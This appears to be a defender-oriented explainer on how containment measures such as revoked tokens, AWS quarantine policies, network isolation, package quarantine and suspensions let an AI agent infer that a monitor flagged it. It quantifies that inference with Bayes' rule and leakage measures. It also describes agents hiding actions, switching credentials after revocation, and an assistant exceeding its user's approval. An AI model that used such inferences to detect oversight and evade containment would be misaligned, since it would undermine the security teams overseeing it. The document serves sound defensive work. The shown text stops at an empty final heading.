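# How containment tells an AI agent it was flagged: revoked credentials, quarantined resources and suspended accounts

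## What containment is and why an agent can notice it

In computer security, containment is a change to access or environment that limits harm while people investigate an incident. A security team may revoke a password, narrow permissions, cut a machine off from the network or suspend an account. Security teams developed these measures against human intruders and malicious software, and now apply them to AI agents. These agents are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a programming interface. Each measure changes something the agent works with, so the agent can often notice the change and may draw a conclusion about the reason for it.

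Suppose a company gives an agent the job of repairing its invoicing script. While working, the agent opens an unrelated file of salary records, then goes back to the script. Twenty minutes later it tries to save its changes, and the server rejects its token, the string of characters that had proved its identity all morning. Nobody has told the agent that it did anything wrong, but it has some evidence that it was flagged, because the token stopped working shortly after it read a file outside its task. Tokens also expire, and administrators replace them on a schedule, so this evidence is far from proof.

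On the company's side, a monitor had noticed the salary file in the logs. A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions and can flag them as suspicious. The flag stays inside the monitoring system, where the agent cannot read it, and the suspicion may be mistaken (perhaps somebody had saved the salary file in the invoicing folder). A member of the security team then revoked the token, making it invalid before it would have expired.

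A credential is anything that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, key or token. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes agents as using secret keys or tokens to identify themselves to services and to one another. An agent without valid credentials can still produce text, but it cannot use most of its tools.

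For the defender's purposes, an agent has noticed containment if the model's next steps take account of a likely flag. The words "notice" and "infer" don't imply an inner life here. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors, agent systems insert the data that tools return into the model's context window, the running text from which the model works. When a token is rejected, the error appears there like any other result, though error messages vary in how much they reveal.

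### Three ways to learn of a flag

The most direct way for an agent to learn it was flagged is an explicit verdict, a message telling it that somebody judged its action unacceptable. In the invoicing case, the message might read, "You opened a file outside your task. Do not do this again." The agent has little left to infer, and the defender decides whether to send the message and how to word it.

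A system can block an action when the agent attempts it, for example by refusing to open the salary file. The agent then knows which action failed, but not whether anyone suspects it, because many refusals come from fixed rules that apply to everybody. A file permission that an administrator set two years ago, for instance, works without a person looking. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several controls that block actions, including deny lists, human approval for important steps and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. A block can still lead to a flag, because the same agencies ask operators to give priority to reviewing cases in which an agent triggers a guardrail or a human reviewer denies an action.

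When a defender changes an agent's access after an action, the action itself succeeds. The agent reads the file, for example, and loses some of its access later. It has to work out for itself which action caused the loss, and in twenty minutes it may have taken dozens of other steps that could be the cause. A defender sends a verdict to inform the agent, but revokes a token to stop harm. Anything the agent learns from the revocation is a by-product, and a team that thinks only about the harm may overlook it.

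The routes can overlap. An account suspension with a notice giving the reason is both containment and an explicit verdict. Containment raises a separate problem only when the defender has reason to keep the flag secret, or has not considered whether to do so.

### Between detection and eradication

Containment is an established step in incident response. The 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Special Publication 800-61 Revision 2, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In April 2025, NIST replaced it with Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which organizes the work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation,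 while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Containment and eradication both fall under Respond. Revision 3 defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication follows where necessary, to eliminate entry points and anything else that would let the intruder return.

In the invoicing agent's case, the monitor's flag is part of detection, and revoking the token is containment. The team then has to find out whether the agent holds a second token or has left a scheduled job running under another account. Eradication means removing every such way in. Recovery might mean giving the agent a new token that opens only the invoicing folder.

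The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives federal agencies more operational detail in its *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024). It describes the aim of containment as preventing further damage by removing the adversary's access. The measures include isolating affected systems, changing firewall filters, replacing private keys and revoking privileged access. Teams with mature capabilities may also direct the adversary into a sandbox, an isolated environment, to watch what it does. Before moving to eradication, a team should have accounted for every means of persistent access. If it finds new signs of compromise, it returns to analysis.

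Containment and eradication overlap. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached user accounts under eradication. CISA puts revoking privileged access under containment but resetting passwords on compromised accounts under eradication. The purpose of a step distinguishes the two stages better than the technique does. Suspending an account to stop harm while the investigation continues is containment, and closing it permanently once the investigators know what happened is eradication. In both cases, an agent that tries to log in finds that the account no longer works.

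This order of work makes containment an awkward time to reveal anything, because the defender knows of at least one suspicious action but usually has not yet found the rest. According to Nelson and colleagues, response and recovery were usually complete within a day or two when the 2012 guide was written, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. Incidents with a single agent may be much shorter. But if the investigation continues after containment, the contained party may know it was flagged before the defender knows what else it can reach.

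### Why a tip-off matters, and when it does not

A tip-off is anything that lets the contained party infer that somebody has detected it. CISA warns that some adversaries watch the defensive response and change their methods to escape it, and it asks defenders to learn as much as possible about an attacker's capabilities and likely reactions. It also advises responders to telephone the users of compromised machines rather than email them, since an intruder may be reading the email, and not to submit malware samples to public analysis services.

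The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the authorities of the same five countries, is more specific about how a warned intruder may react:

- It may hide its tracks, or change its methods so that the investigators' indicators no longer match.
- It may hurry into more damaging actions, such as setting off ransomware.
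- It may move to another foothold, a way into the system that survives the loss of the first.

The advisory's example of the last of these is resetting credentials too early. The intruder probably holds several, and will use another, create new ones or forge the tickets that a network accepts as proof of a login. Blocking the servers an intruder operates from has a similar weakness, because new servers are cheap and the defender can no longer see the traffic once the intruder switches to them.

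AI agents could also warn others, because many of them exchange messages with other agents as part of their ordinary work. Like human intruders, they might conceal what they have done, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors list the risk that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. However, the agencies' advice about tip-offs comes from experience with human intruders, and it does not give rates for how often a warned intruder destroys evidence or speeds up. There is even less reason to assume that software would do so at the same rates.

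There is also a simple case in which the tip-off costs nothing. If the team halts the agent's process, the model receives no further input and cannot notice anything. If the process keeps running but every credential is dead and the network is closed, the agent may work out exactly what has happened and have no means of acting on it. What the knowledge is worth to the agent depends on the access that survives. (A message that it sent earlier, or a note in a memory that later runs can read, counts as surviving access for this purpose.)

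So much depends on whether containment is complete, and the defender may be wrong about that. CISA asks teams to consider whether containment will be full, partial or of unknown extent. Unknown extent seems the most troublesome, since a team may mistake partial containment for full containment. *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026), written for the security vendor Reco, points out that cached sessions and refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, can outlast an incomplete revocation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related flaw in systems that check permissions once at start-up and not at each request, so an old approval stays in force after circumstances change. A company with either weakness could revoke the invoicing agent's token and thereby alert the agent without stopping it.

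None of this makes a good general case for delaying containment. Nelson and colleagues recognise a trade-off between recovering quickly and observing the attacker for longer, but they warn that intentional delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. Nakash more firmly favours immediate containment as the default where an agent is exposing sensitive data or making privileged changes, and says a delayed revocation should be an explicit, documented decision with a time limit. Tipping off the agent is a drawback of containment, but in many incidents it will do less harm than continued access would.

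### What differs when the suspect is an AI agent

Speed is the most obvious difference. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, estimates that an agent can carry out thousands of operations across several systems if detection is delayed by some hours, so twenty minutes is a long time to leave a suspect agent running. The agent can also react quickly when it loses access, and may try its remaining credentials before an analyst finishes writing up the first alert.

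The five-country guidance recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and Nelson and colleagues suggest letting security tools quarantine malicious files or halt infected containers (isolated software environments) without waiting for a person. Automatic containment limits the damage, but it also makes the trigger easier for the agent to identify because the consequence follows sooner. If an agent loses its token two seconds after opening a salary file, fewer other actions could explain the loss than if it loses the token twenty minutes later.

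Agents also run in many copies. Some systems create sub-agents for parts of a task, and one organisation may have installed the same agent in several departments. In Nakash's example, 40 accounts have installed the same integration, so revoking one grant of access deals with one incident and leaves 39 identical exposures in place. If several agents share a key, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list among the practices that make keys easy to steal, revoking it cuts off all of them, including those that never opened the salary file. Because containment may affect one copy or several, a defender has to ask which of them received the signal.

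The advice on tip-offs assumes an adversary who wants to stay, but an agent may have no such aim. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention in August to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The assistant was doing what its user had asked, by means the user had not approved. Kovrr claims that most agent incidents involve no intruder and that the agent acts within its configuration, using credentials its owner issued, which leaves eradication with nothing to remove. The post gives no count to support "most", and the company has an interest in the claim, but such cases do occur.

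The cause of suspicious activity may remain uncertain well after the team has acted. Nakash distinguishes a user's legitimate instruction, an instruction that an outsider planted in a document the agent read, and a stolen token used by someone else. All three can look like authorised activity in an application's logs, so a defender usually has to choose a containment measure before knowing what sort of party it will affect. An agent without hostile intent might treat a revoked token as an obstacle to finishing the script and look for another credential, without trying to escape detection. The defender would then see a second credential come into use soon after the first was revoked, much as with a determined intruder.

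Finally, the flag may be wrong. Nelson and colleagues observe that anomalies can have benign as well as malicious origins, and they ask responders to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. CISA gives the example of a network administrator who updates software with remote tools that look like an intruder's. Automatic containment may act before anyone checks for a false positive. An agent that opened a misfiled salary record in good faith loses its token just as one that was collecting salary data to send elsewhere does. From the rejected token, either agent can infer that somebody may have flagged it, but not whether the flag was deserved.

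## What each containment action looks like to the agent

How much an agent can infer from losing access depends partly on the wording of the refusal. A service can return just an error code or a sentence naming the rule that blocked the request. The defender often can't control this, because the wording is set by protocol standards and the defaults of cloud providers, who mostly want to help honest users find out what went wrong.

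Agents also tend to learn of changes late, since they usually discover a lost permission by trying to use it. If a team revokes a token at noon and the agent next needs it at four, the agent has no sign of the change until then.

### Tokens and keys

Many services follow OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a program gets an access token from an authorization server and presents it to the service that holds the data. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the rules for bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A service that rejects a request can return one of three error codes. The code `invalid_request` means that the request was malformed, `insufficient_scope` means that the token does not cover what the program asked for, and `invalid_token` means that the token is expired, revoked, malformed or invalid for another reason.

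Expiry and revocation therefore look the same if the service sends only the code. In Jones and Hardt's sample response, a token lasts 3,600 seconds. An agent working an eight-hour day with such tokens would see about eight of them expire, with no security team involved.

The standard also lets a service add a short description for developers, and the example is "The access token expired". If a service sends that description for expired tokens and a different one, or none, for revoked tokens, the agent can tell them apart. Other services reveal less. Oracle's *RESTlets and REST Web Services Authentication Errors* lists a single description, "Invalid login attempt", for expired, revoked and malformed tokens alike. (A defender may also make errors uniform on purpose, to hide a revocation among ordinary expiries.)

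Sometimes a service cannot tell the agent why its token was rejected because the service never received the reason. Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, describes how a service can query the authorization server about a token presented to it. If the token is active, the response may include the user, the permitted actions and the expiry time. If it is inactive, Richer advises the authorization server to report only that, without the reason, to avoid disclosing too much of its own state to a third party, in this case the querying service. This also prevents the service from revealing the reason to an intruder, though that was not the purpose of the advice. Because this is a recommendation, an authorization server may still include the reason.

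After an `invalid_token` error, Jones and Hardt allow the program to request a new token and try again. The software around the model can do this automatically, before the model reads any error. What happens next depends on how thorough the revocation was:

- After an ordinary expiry, the renewal succeeds and work continues.
- If the team revoked the access token but left the refresh token alone, the renewal also succeeds. The agent may notice nothing, but only because containment has failed.
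- If the team revoked both, the renewal fails too, and the model sees an error that a retry did not fix.

Scheduled rotation can cause the same persistent failure if nobody gives the agent the new credential, and so can a configuration mistake that garbles the token. When a long-lived key with no expiry date fails, there are fewer innocent explanations, because the key can't have expired.

### The delay between revocation and failure

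A revoked token may keep working at some services for a while. Richer's "OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection" allows a service to cache the authorization server's response, which reduces network traffic, but the service may then accept a revoked token until the cached response expires. Suppose a team revokes the invoicing agent's token at 10:20. The code server checks every request, so it refuses the agent immediately. The file store last checked at 10:19 and caches responses for ten minutes, so it accepts the token until 10:29. The agent loses access to the two services nine minutes apart because of a single revocation, and it might mistake the first loss for a fault in the code server.

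Richer forbids caching an answer beyond the token's expiry time, and suggests turning caching off entirely in highly sensitive environments, although this increases traffic. Shorter cache times improve containment, but they also make the failure happen sooner after the action that prompted it.

Some services don't check tokens with the authorization server. A structured token, such as a JSON Web Token, can carry its permissions and expiry time under a digital signature, and a service can verify these by itself. If the service checks nothing else, it will accept a revoked token until the token expires. A one-hour token revoked after five minutes would keep working for another 55. The agent then sees its token expire on schedule, and the only unusual event is the failed renewal.

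Delays can be much longer when a user logs in to one company's service through another company's identity system. According to Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing*, services that relied on such logins had no way to receive security updates after the initial login, although sessions often last days or weeks. The OpenID Foundation has since approved a standard for sending these updates. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages that one provider can send to tell another that it has revoked a session, changed a credential or reassessed a user's risk. The profile applies to "human or robotic users", which seems to include AI agents.

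The profile has separate fields for the reasons given to administrators and to users. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale reserve the first for logging and auditing and the second for display to an end user. In their example of a revoked session, the administrator's version is "Landspeed Policy Violation: C076E82F" and the user's version is "Access attempt from multiple regions." Both fields are optional and are sent between services, so an agent sees neither unless the receiving service displays it. But an agent that operates a website through a browser is in the end user's position and could read the user's version. That version is arguably more revealing here, because it describes the suspicious behaviour in plain words, while the administrator's version gives a policy name and a code. A team that wants to keep a flag secret therefore has to check both fields.

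### Narrower permissions

When a team narrows an agent's permissions, the agent's credential stays valid. The agent can still log in and do much of its work, but certain requests start to fail. Under OAuth, the service would return an `insufficient_scope` error and might list the permission the request needs.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) documents its refusals in more detail in *Troubleshoot access denied error messages*. The simplest message states that a user is not authorized to perform an action on a resource, but most messages add some context. An implicit denial means that no policy allows the action, and the message includes a phrase such as "because no identity-based policy allows" it. An explicit denial means that a policy forbids the action, and the message includes "with an explicit deny" and the type of policy.

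The refusal an agent sees therefore depends on how the team removes access. If the team deletes a permission, the agent gets the implicit form, as it would for an action it was never allowed to take. If the team adds a prohibition, the agent learns that a rule forbids the action, though the rule may be years old and apply to the whole company. Neither form shows when access changed, but the agent can check its own record, which may show that the same request succeeded an hour earlier.

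AWS has made its access denied messages more specific over time. In 2021 it began to include the type of policy that denied the request. On 21 January 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the messages would also include the policy's Amazon Resource Name (ARN), which identifies the specific policy. *Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs* explains that administrators previously had to search through every policy of the relevant type. AWS includes the ARN only when the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, which would normally be true of an agent that a company runs inside its own AWS account. The messages do not include the policy's contents. AWS is introducing the change gradually across its services.

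Some ARNs reveal more than others. The ARN of a service control policy, which limits what accounts across an organisation can do, ends in an opaque code. The ARNs of some other kinds of policy end in a name that somebody chose, and AWS gives examples such as "HRAccessPolicy" and "DeveloperPermissionBoundary". If a security team named a policy "SuspectedAgentRestriction", the agent could find that name in its next error message, and the team would have accidentally come close to telling it outright that it was under suspicion. The team can easily avoid this by choosing a neutral name.

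An agent can get similar refusals for reasons unrelated to containment. Those AWS lists include expired temporary credentials, conditions a request fails to meet and extra limits on a temporary session. Administrators may also remove permissions they believe nobody uses.

### A quarantine policy that names its own purpose

AWS applies a ready-made policy called AWSCompromisedKeyQuarantineV3 when a user's credentials have been compromised or exposed publicly. The policy's description includes the instruction "Do NOT remove this policy." As of its last edit in March 2026, the policy blocks many actions, including starting virtual machines, creating users and access keys, reading stored files and calling AI models through AWS's Bedrock service.

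The key still works for everything not on the list. AWS says it does this to limit the risk without disrupting production systems. An agent using the key would see some requests succeed as before and others fail, much as it would after any reduction in permissions.

If a refusal under this policy follows the 2026 format, it would end with an identifier containing "CompromisedKeyQuarantine". This is an inference, because AWS's examples of the new format use other policies. It is also unclear how the rule about matching accounts applies, because AWS, not the customer, owns the quarantine policy. But a defender would be unwise to assume that the name stays hidden.

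The policy's name usually means that the key was compromised or publicly exposed. Elastic's *AWS IAM CompromisedKeyQuarantine Policy Attached to User*, written for teams that monitor cloud accounts, states that false positives should be rare because AWS itself attaches the policy in response to such exposure or compromise. But the policy doesn't show that whoever is using the key did anything suspicious. A developer may have pasted the key into a public code repository, and an agent sharing that key would lose the same rights.

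AWS informs the account's owner separately, through its health dashboard, an email and a support case that identifies the exposed key. The owner gets a much fuller explanation than the key's user, but an agent that handles the owner's email might read it too.

### Isolated machines

Network isolation cuts a machine off while leaving it switched on. According to Microsoft, when its security product Defender isolates a device, it blocks all external network connections except those to the security services it needs. Files stay where they are and local programs can keep running. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* notes that analysts still receive data from the machine through the remaining channel, so they can watch what an agent does after the connection drops.

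A team can also leave some connections open. Ping Identity, whose software can send isolation requests to Defender, describes two modes. Full isolation blocks everything except Defender's own traffic, while selective isolation permits limited connections for specific applications. *Maintain connectivity for essential services with selective network isolation* (amibarayev, 2025) describes exemptions for particular devices, processes and internet addresses. An agent on a selectively isolated machine may be able to reach one server but not another, and a firewall mistake could easily have the same effect.

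What the model observes depends on where it runs. Many agents use a model on a provider's servers, while a program on the local machine carries out the model's instructions and returns the results. If isolating the machine blocks the link between them, the model receives nothing more and cannot detect the isolation. If the controlling program runs elsewhere and sends commands to the isolated machine, those commands time out. If the model and its tools are all on the isolated machine, local commands still work but requests to outside addresses fail. An outage, a dropped private-network connection or routine maintenance can also cause any of these effects.

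South Dakota State University's *Device Isolation*, a help page for staff and students, describes an immediate Windows pop-up with the text "Your administrator has caused Microsoft Defender to disconnect your device. Contact your help desk." The message stays in the notification centre for users who miss it. It gives no reason for the disconnection, but it rules out an ordinary network fault. An agent that works from screenshots could read it, but one that works through a command line would probably see only connection errors.

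*Announcing device isolation support for Linux* (Artzi, 2023) describes the same arrangement, in which Defender cuts the device's network access but keeps its own connection to it. Many Linux servers have no desktop, however, so a pop-up could not appear on them.

Even a clear isolation notice does not show that the suspicion was right. Microsoft applies automatic isolation only when its system reaches a verdict at 99% precision. At that rate, about one in every hundred automatic isolations would be a false alarm.

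### Quarantined packages

Containment can also apply to something the agent has published. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the public library from which programmers install Python software. It introduced project quarantine because it had only one full-time security employee, and malicious software could remain available until an administrator found time to remove it (PyPI, 2024). A quarantined project stays on PyPI, but its owner cannot modify it, and the index that installation programs read no longer lists it. Owners, security researchers and administrators can see that it is in quarantine.

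Other people can also see that a project is quarantined. The public page of one such project, PyPI's "pypi-demo-package", carries a notice that administrators need to review the project before they can restore it. In August 2025, PyPI began marking projects as active, archived or quarantined in the data it serves to other programs (PyPI, 2025). Before then, Jon had worked out a substitute, described in *Detecting Quarantined Packages*, a post on the Python community's forum. He compared the answers of two PyPI interfaces, one of which returned "not found" for a quarantined project.

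An agent could therefore learn that a package it published was quarantined even if all its credentials, including its publishing token, had been revoked, as long as it could still reach the internet.

An agent cannot tell from the marker what the administrators have concluded. According to its description, "pypi-demo-package" is a harmless placeholder, registered so that new users at a company would not install the wrong package, but its page shows the same notice as a malicious package's would. If an agent only wanted to install somebody else's package, the quarantine is no evidence that anyone suspects the agent.

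A refused upload can have innocent causes. PyPI (2025) allows owners to archive their own projects, which blocks new uploads and puts a notice on the project page until the owner reverses it. PyPI also rejects new files for any release older than 14 days, to limit the damage from stolen publishing tokens. An agent adding a file to an old release could mistake this rejection for a response to something it had done. It could correct the mistake by checking the project's status marker, which would still be "active".

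### Suspended accounts and missing content

Many suspension notices are too vague to be an explicit verdict. A notice might contain the phrase "unusual activity" or a request to contact support. The service may also email the explanation to the account's registered address. If a human employee reads that mailbox, they learn the reason, while the agent sees only that it can no longer log in.

A login failure without a reason is harder to interpret. Oracle's "Invalid login attempt" message could as easily follow a mistyped password as a suspension. Logins also fail when passwords expire, services lock accounts after repeated errors, or identity systems break down. The agent might notice a suspension within seconds if the service ends its current session, or only when the session expires and it has to log in again.

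An administrator can also leave the account alone and remove what it produced, such as a post, a file or a code repository. The agent notices only if it, or something it works with, tries to access the item again. The request typically returns a "not found" error, which could also mean that a colleague deleted the item, its address changed or the agent misspelled the address. Routine cleanup by a colleague could explain one missing item, but it is a less plausible explanation when everything the account made disappears on the same afternoon.

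### Stopped runs

Once a team ends an agent's run, only those outside the run can learn anything from the stop. If the agent was a sub-agent, the agent that assigned its task may wait for an answer that never comes. A later run of the same agent may find a half-written file and a log that breaks off mid-step. Crashes, memory shortages, time limits, spending caps and a user closing the window all leave similar traces. The later run could learn far more if the system writes "terminated by security" in a log available to it, so where a team records its reason matters as much as the wording.

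A team can pause a run instead of ending it. When the process resumes after an investigation, the agent may find that the clock has jumped forward two hours and its tokens have expired, which would also happen if it were running on a laptop that went to sleep.

| Action | What the defender changes | What the agent observes | How soon | Innocent causes that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a token or key | Makes the credential invalid | Authentication error, often without a reason; renewal may also fail | Next use, or later if services cache answers or check only the expiry time | Expiry, rotation, configuration mistake |
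| Narrow permissions | Removes a permission or adds a prohibition | Some requests fail while others work; the refusal may identify the policy | Next attempt at an affected action | Old company-wide rule, unmet condition, permission clean-up |
| Apply AWS's quarantine policy | Blocks a fixed list of risky actions | Partial loss of access, possibly with the policy's name in the error | Next attempt at a listed action | Few for the key, but somebody else may have exposed it |
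| Isolate a machine | Cuts most or all network traffic; leaves the machine running | Connection errors, time-outs or nothing; a pop-up on Windows | At once if a connection is in use, otherwise at the next request | Outage, firewall mistake, maintenance |
| Quarantine a package | Stops installation and changes by the owner | Refused changes, a public notice and a machine-readable status | Next upload or status check | For a refused upload alone: archiving, the 14-day rule |
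| Suspend an account with notice | Disables the account and explains why | A message that may amount to an explicit verdict | When the agent reads the notice | Few if the notice is specific; a mistaken suspension reads the same |
| Disable an account without a reason | Blocks login and perhaps ends current sessions | Login failure | At once, or when the session ends | Wrong or expired password, lockout, outage |
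| Remove content | Deletes or hides posts, files or repositories | "Not found" error | When something looks for the content | Deletion by a colleague, changed address |
| End the run | Stops the agent's process | Nothing; others may find unfinished work | Never for that run; later for survivors and successors | Crash, time limit, spending cap, user closing the window |

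## How strongly a change in access points to a flag

Most of the changes an agent can notice also happen for reasons unrelated to a flag. A failed token is evidence of a flag only if tokens fail more often for flagged agents than for others, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule uses the two failure rates to calculate how much a failure raises the odds of a flag.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades, gives the rule in this form:

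posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For an agent that has lost access to something, the terms mean the following:

- The prior odds are the odds that a monitor has flagged the agent, before the agent takes the loss into account. They depend partly on what the agent has just done.
- The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the loss is if a monitor has flagged the agent than if none has. Turing calls it the "factor".
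- The posterior odds are the odds of a flag once the agent takes the loss into account.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, because real rates differ between companies. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a monitor flagged the invoicing agent after it opened the salary file. In any given hour, the agent's token has a 2% chance of failing for ordinary reasons in a way that renewal does not fix. If a monitor did flag the agent, there is an 80% chance that the security team revokes the token within the hour.

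A flagged agent's token keeps working for the hour only if the team does not revoke it (20%) and no ordinary fault breaks it (98%). The chance of both is 19.6%, so the token fails with probability 80.4%. An unflagged agent's token fails with probability 2%, so the likelihood ratio is 80.4 divided by 2, or 40.2. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 40.2 gives posterior odds of about 0.41, or a probability of about 29% that the agent was flagged.

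In 10,000 such hours, a monitor flags the agent in 100, and a token fails in about 80 of those. The other 9,900 hours produce 198 ordinary failures, so about 80 of the 278 failures follow a flag. A failed token therefore makes a flag about 29 times as probable as before, but an innocent explanation is still more likely.

If the token works for the whole hour, that is evidence too. The probability of a flag then falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

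Suppose the agent also has a separate login to the company's shared folders, and it can no longer open the salary file, although everything else still opens. Suppose this happens in 50% of hours with a flag and 0.5% of hours without one (somebody may have moved the file because it was in the wrong folder). Losing access is therefore 100 times as likely with a flag as without one. If the loss is independent of the token failure, the odds of a flag rise from 0.41 to about 41, and the probability rises to about 98%.

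Turing measured evidence in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that he could add rather than multiply. On this scale, zero means even odds, and the agent's odds of having been flagged start at about −20. The token failure adds 16 and the lost file adds 20, for a total of about 16. Neither loss alone would raise the odds much above even, but together they raise them to about 40 to 1.

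### What makes the evidence stronger or weaker

The rate of ordinary failures affects the result most in this example. The table changes one assumption at a time and gives the result when a failed token is the only evidence.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 29% |
| Ordinary failures in 0.1% of hours | 800 | 89% |
| Ordinary failures in 10% of hours | 8 | 8% |
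| Every flag leads to revocation within the hour | 50 | 34% |
| Prior probability of a flag is 10% | 40 | 82% |

Making revocation certain adds only five percentage points, because the likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the ordinary failure rate. With failures in 2% of hours, the limit is 50, however reliably the team acts. A company whose tokens almost never fail therefore gives its agents much clearer signals than one with unreliable systems, even if both respond to flags in the same way. (A defender could also raise the failure rate on purpose.)

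The last row shows the effect of the agent's conduct. An agent that has just done something a monitor would probably flag starts with a higher prior probability of a flag, so the same error gives it more reason to suspect one than it gives an agent that has been doing routine work.

A short delay between the action and the loss also strengthens the evidence. If ordinary failures are spread evenly over time, only about one two-minute period in 1,500 contains one. If an automatic system revokes the token within two minutes for half of all flags, a failure within two minutes of the action has a likelihood ratio of about 750, which raises the probability of a flag to 88%. But an agent that takes a step every few seconds has always done something just before a failure, so the timing is strong evidence only if a monitor might plausibly flag that step.

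A long gap between uses of the token weakens the evidence of a flag. If four hours passed between the last success and the first failure, ordinary causes had about an 8% chance of breaking the token in the meantime. Even if 95% of flags lead to revocation within four hours, the probability of a flag is only about 11%.

A change in access is also stronger evidence of a flag when it affects only what the agent's action involved. An outage or an expired password typically removes access to many things at once, and few ordinary events would remove exactly the file that the agent opened this morning. By contrast, AWS's quarantine policy blocks a fixed list of operations, so the refusals don't match any particular action.

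An agent can compare its access with that of other agents. Suppose 75% of ordinary token failures affect every agent in the department at once, but only 5% of revocations after a flag do. If the invoicing agent learns that its peers are working normally, the probability of a flag rises from 29% to 61%. If their tokens have failed too, the probability drops to about 3%. This comparison is less useful if the agents share a key.

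### Losses with a common cause

The lost file raises the probability from 29% to 98% only because the example treats the loss as independent of the token failure. Turing's condition for multiplying likelihood ratios is that the pieces of evidence are independent both if the theory is true and if it is false. In the invoicing example, agents with a failed token must be no more likely to lose the file than agents with a working one, both among flagged agents and among unflagged agents.

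Losses of access often break this condition. Suppose the agent uses one token for the code server, the file store and the calendar, and all three reject it. If the agent counts each refusal as separate evidence with a ratio of 40.2, it multiplies the prior odds by about 65,000 and concludes that a flag is 99.8% certain. But an ordinary failure of the token would also have produced all three refusals. Once the code server has rejected the token, neither the other two refusals nor ten more attempts with the same token add any evidence, so the probability of a flag is still 29%.

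A less obvious common cause is an administrator tidying up permissions, who might replace old tokens and remove access to misplaced files on the same afternoon. Suppose that 10% of unflagged agents with a failed token also lose access to the salary file, instead of 0.5%. If the figure for flagged agents is still 50%, the likelihood ratio for losing the file drops from 100 to 5, and the final probability drops from 98% to 67%. To combine the two losses correctly, the agent has to estimate how probable losing the file was given that the token had already failed.

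A single revocation or outage can produce dozens of access errors, so treating those errors as independent is a poor approximation. Turing found the same approximation useful for successive letters of a coded message, where it is much more accurate, though he admitted it was "not quite correct".

### The average leak and the single case

A defender may also want to know how much its responses reveal over many cases. Quantitative information flow, a field of computer science, measures how much an observer can learn about another party's actions or secrets from what a system lets the observer see. Here the secret is whether a monitor has flagged the agent, and the agent observes whether its token works.

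*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes a common measure of the leak, which is the observer's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains after the observation. If entropy is the measure of uncertainty, the difference is the mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

X is the secret and Y is the observation. H(X) is the entropy of the secret, in bits, and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A flag with a probability of 1% has 0.081 bits, because "no flag" is nearly always the right answer. Watching the token for an hour reduces this to 0.045 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.036 bits.

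That number is small partly because most hours pass without a flag or a failure, and it gives little idea of what a failed token reveals when one occurs. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, recounts Geoffrey Smith's example of a system that leaks a whole secret, such as a cryptographic key, one time in eight and otherwise leaks nothing. On average, seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains, so the system looks largely secure despite the one-in-eight chance that an attacker gets the key. Mestel explains that an average suits a channel used many times, but not an adversary who sees only one output or a few.

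An agent under containment is usually in the position of that adversary. Suppose one flag in a hundred produces an error that names a policy called "SuspectedAgentRestriction", and nothing else produces that error. If the system revealed nothing else about flags, the mutual information would be less than a thousandth of a bit. But an agent that receives the error can be practically certain that somebody flagged it.

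Smith's alternative measures how much an observation improves the chance of guessing the secret in one try. It works well for the stolen key but badly for the failed token. "No flag" is the best guess both before the failure, at 99%, and after it, at 71%, so the measured leak is zero even though the probability of a flag has risen from 1% to 29%. An agent might well change its behaviour at 29%, so a defender using this measure could miss a real tip-off.

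*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how much a single observation leaks. It divides the probability of each possible secret after the observation by its probability before, then takes the logarithm of the largest result. In the example, a working token leaks about 0.01 bits, a failed one 4.9 bits and the revealing policy name 6.6 bits. A defender could require, for instance, that no observation make a flag more than ten times as probable as before. Revoking the token in the example would break that limit.

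Saeidian and colleagues also define a looser guarantee, which lets a small share of observations exceed the limit. This seems risky for containment, because flags are rare. In the example, the token fails in only 2.8% of hours, so a rule that exempted 5% of hours would have room to exempt every failure. It would be safer to count exceptions only among the hours in which a monitor flags the agent.

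### When the agent does not reason this way

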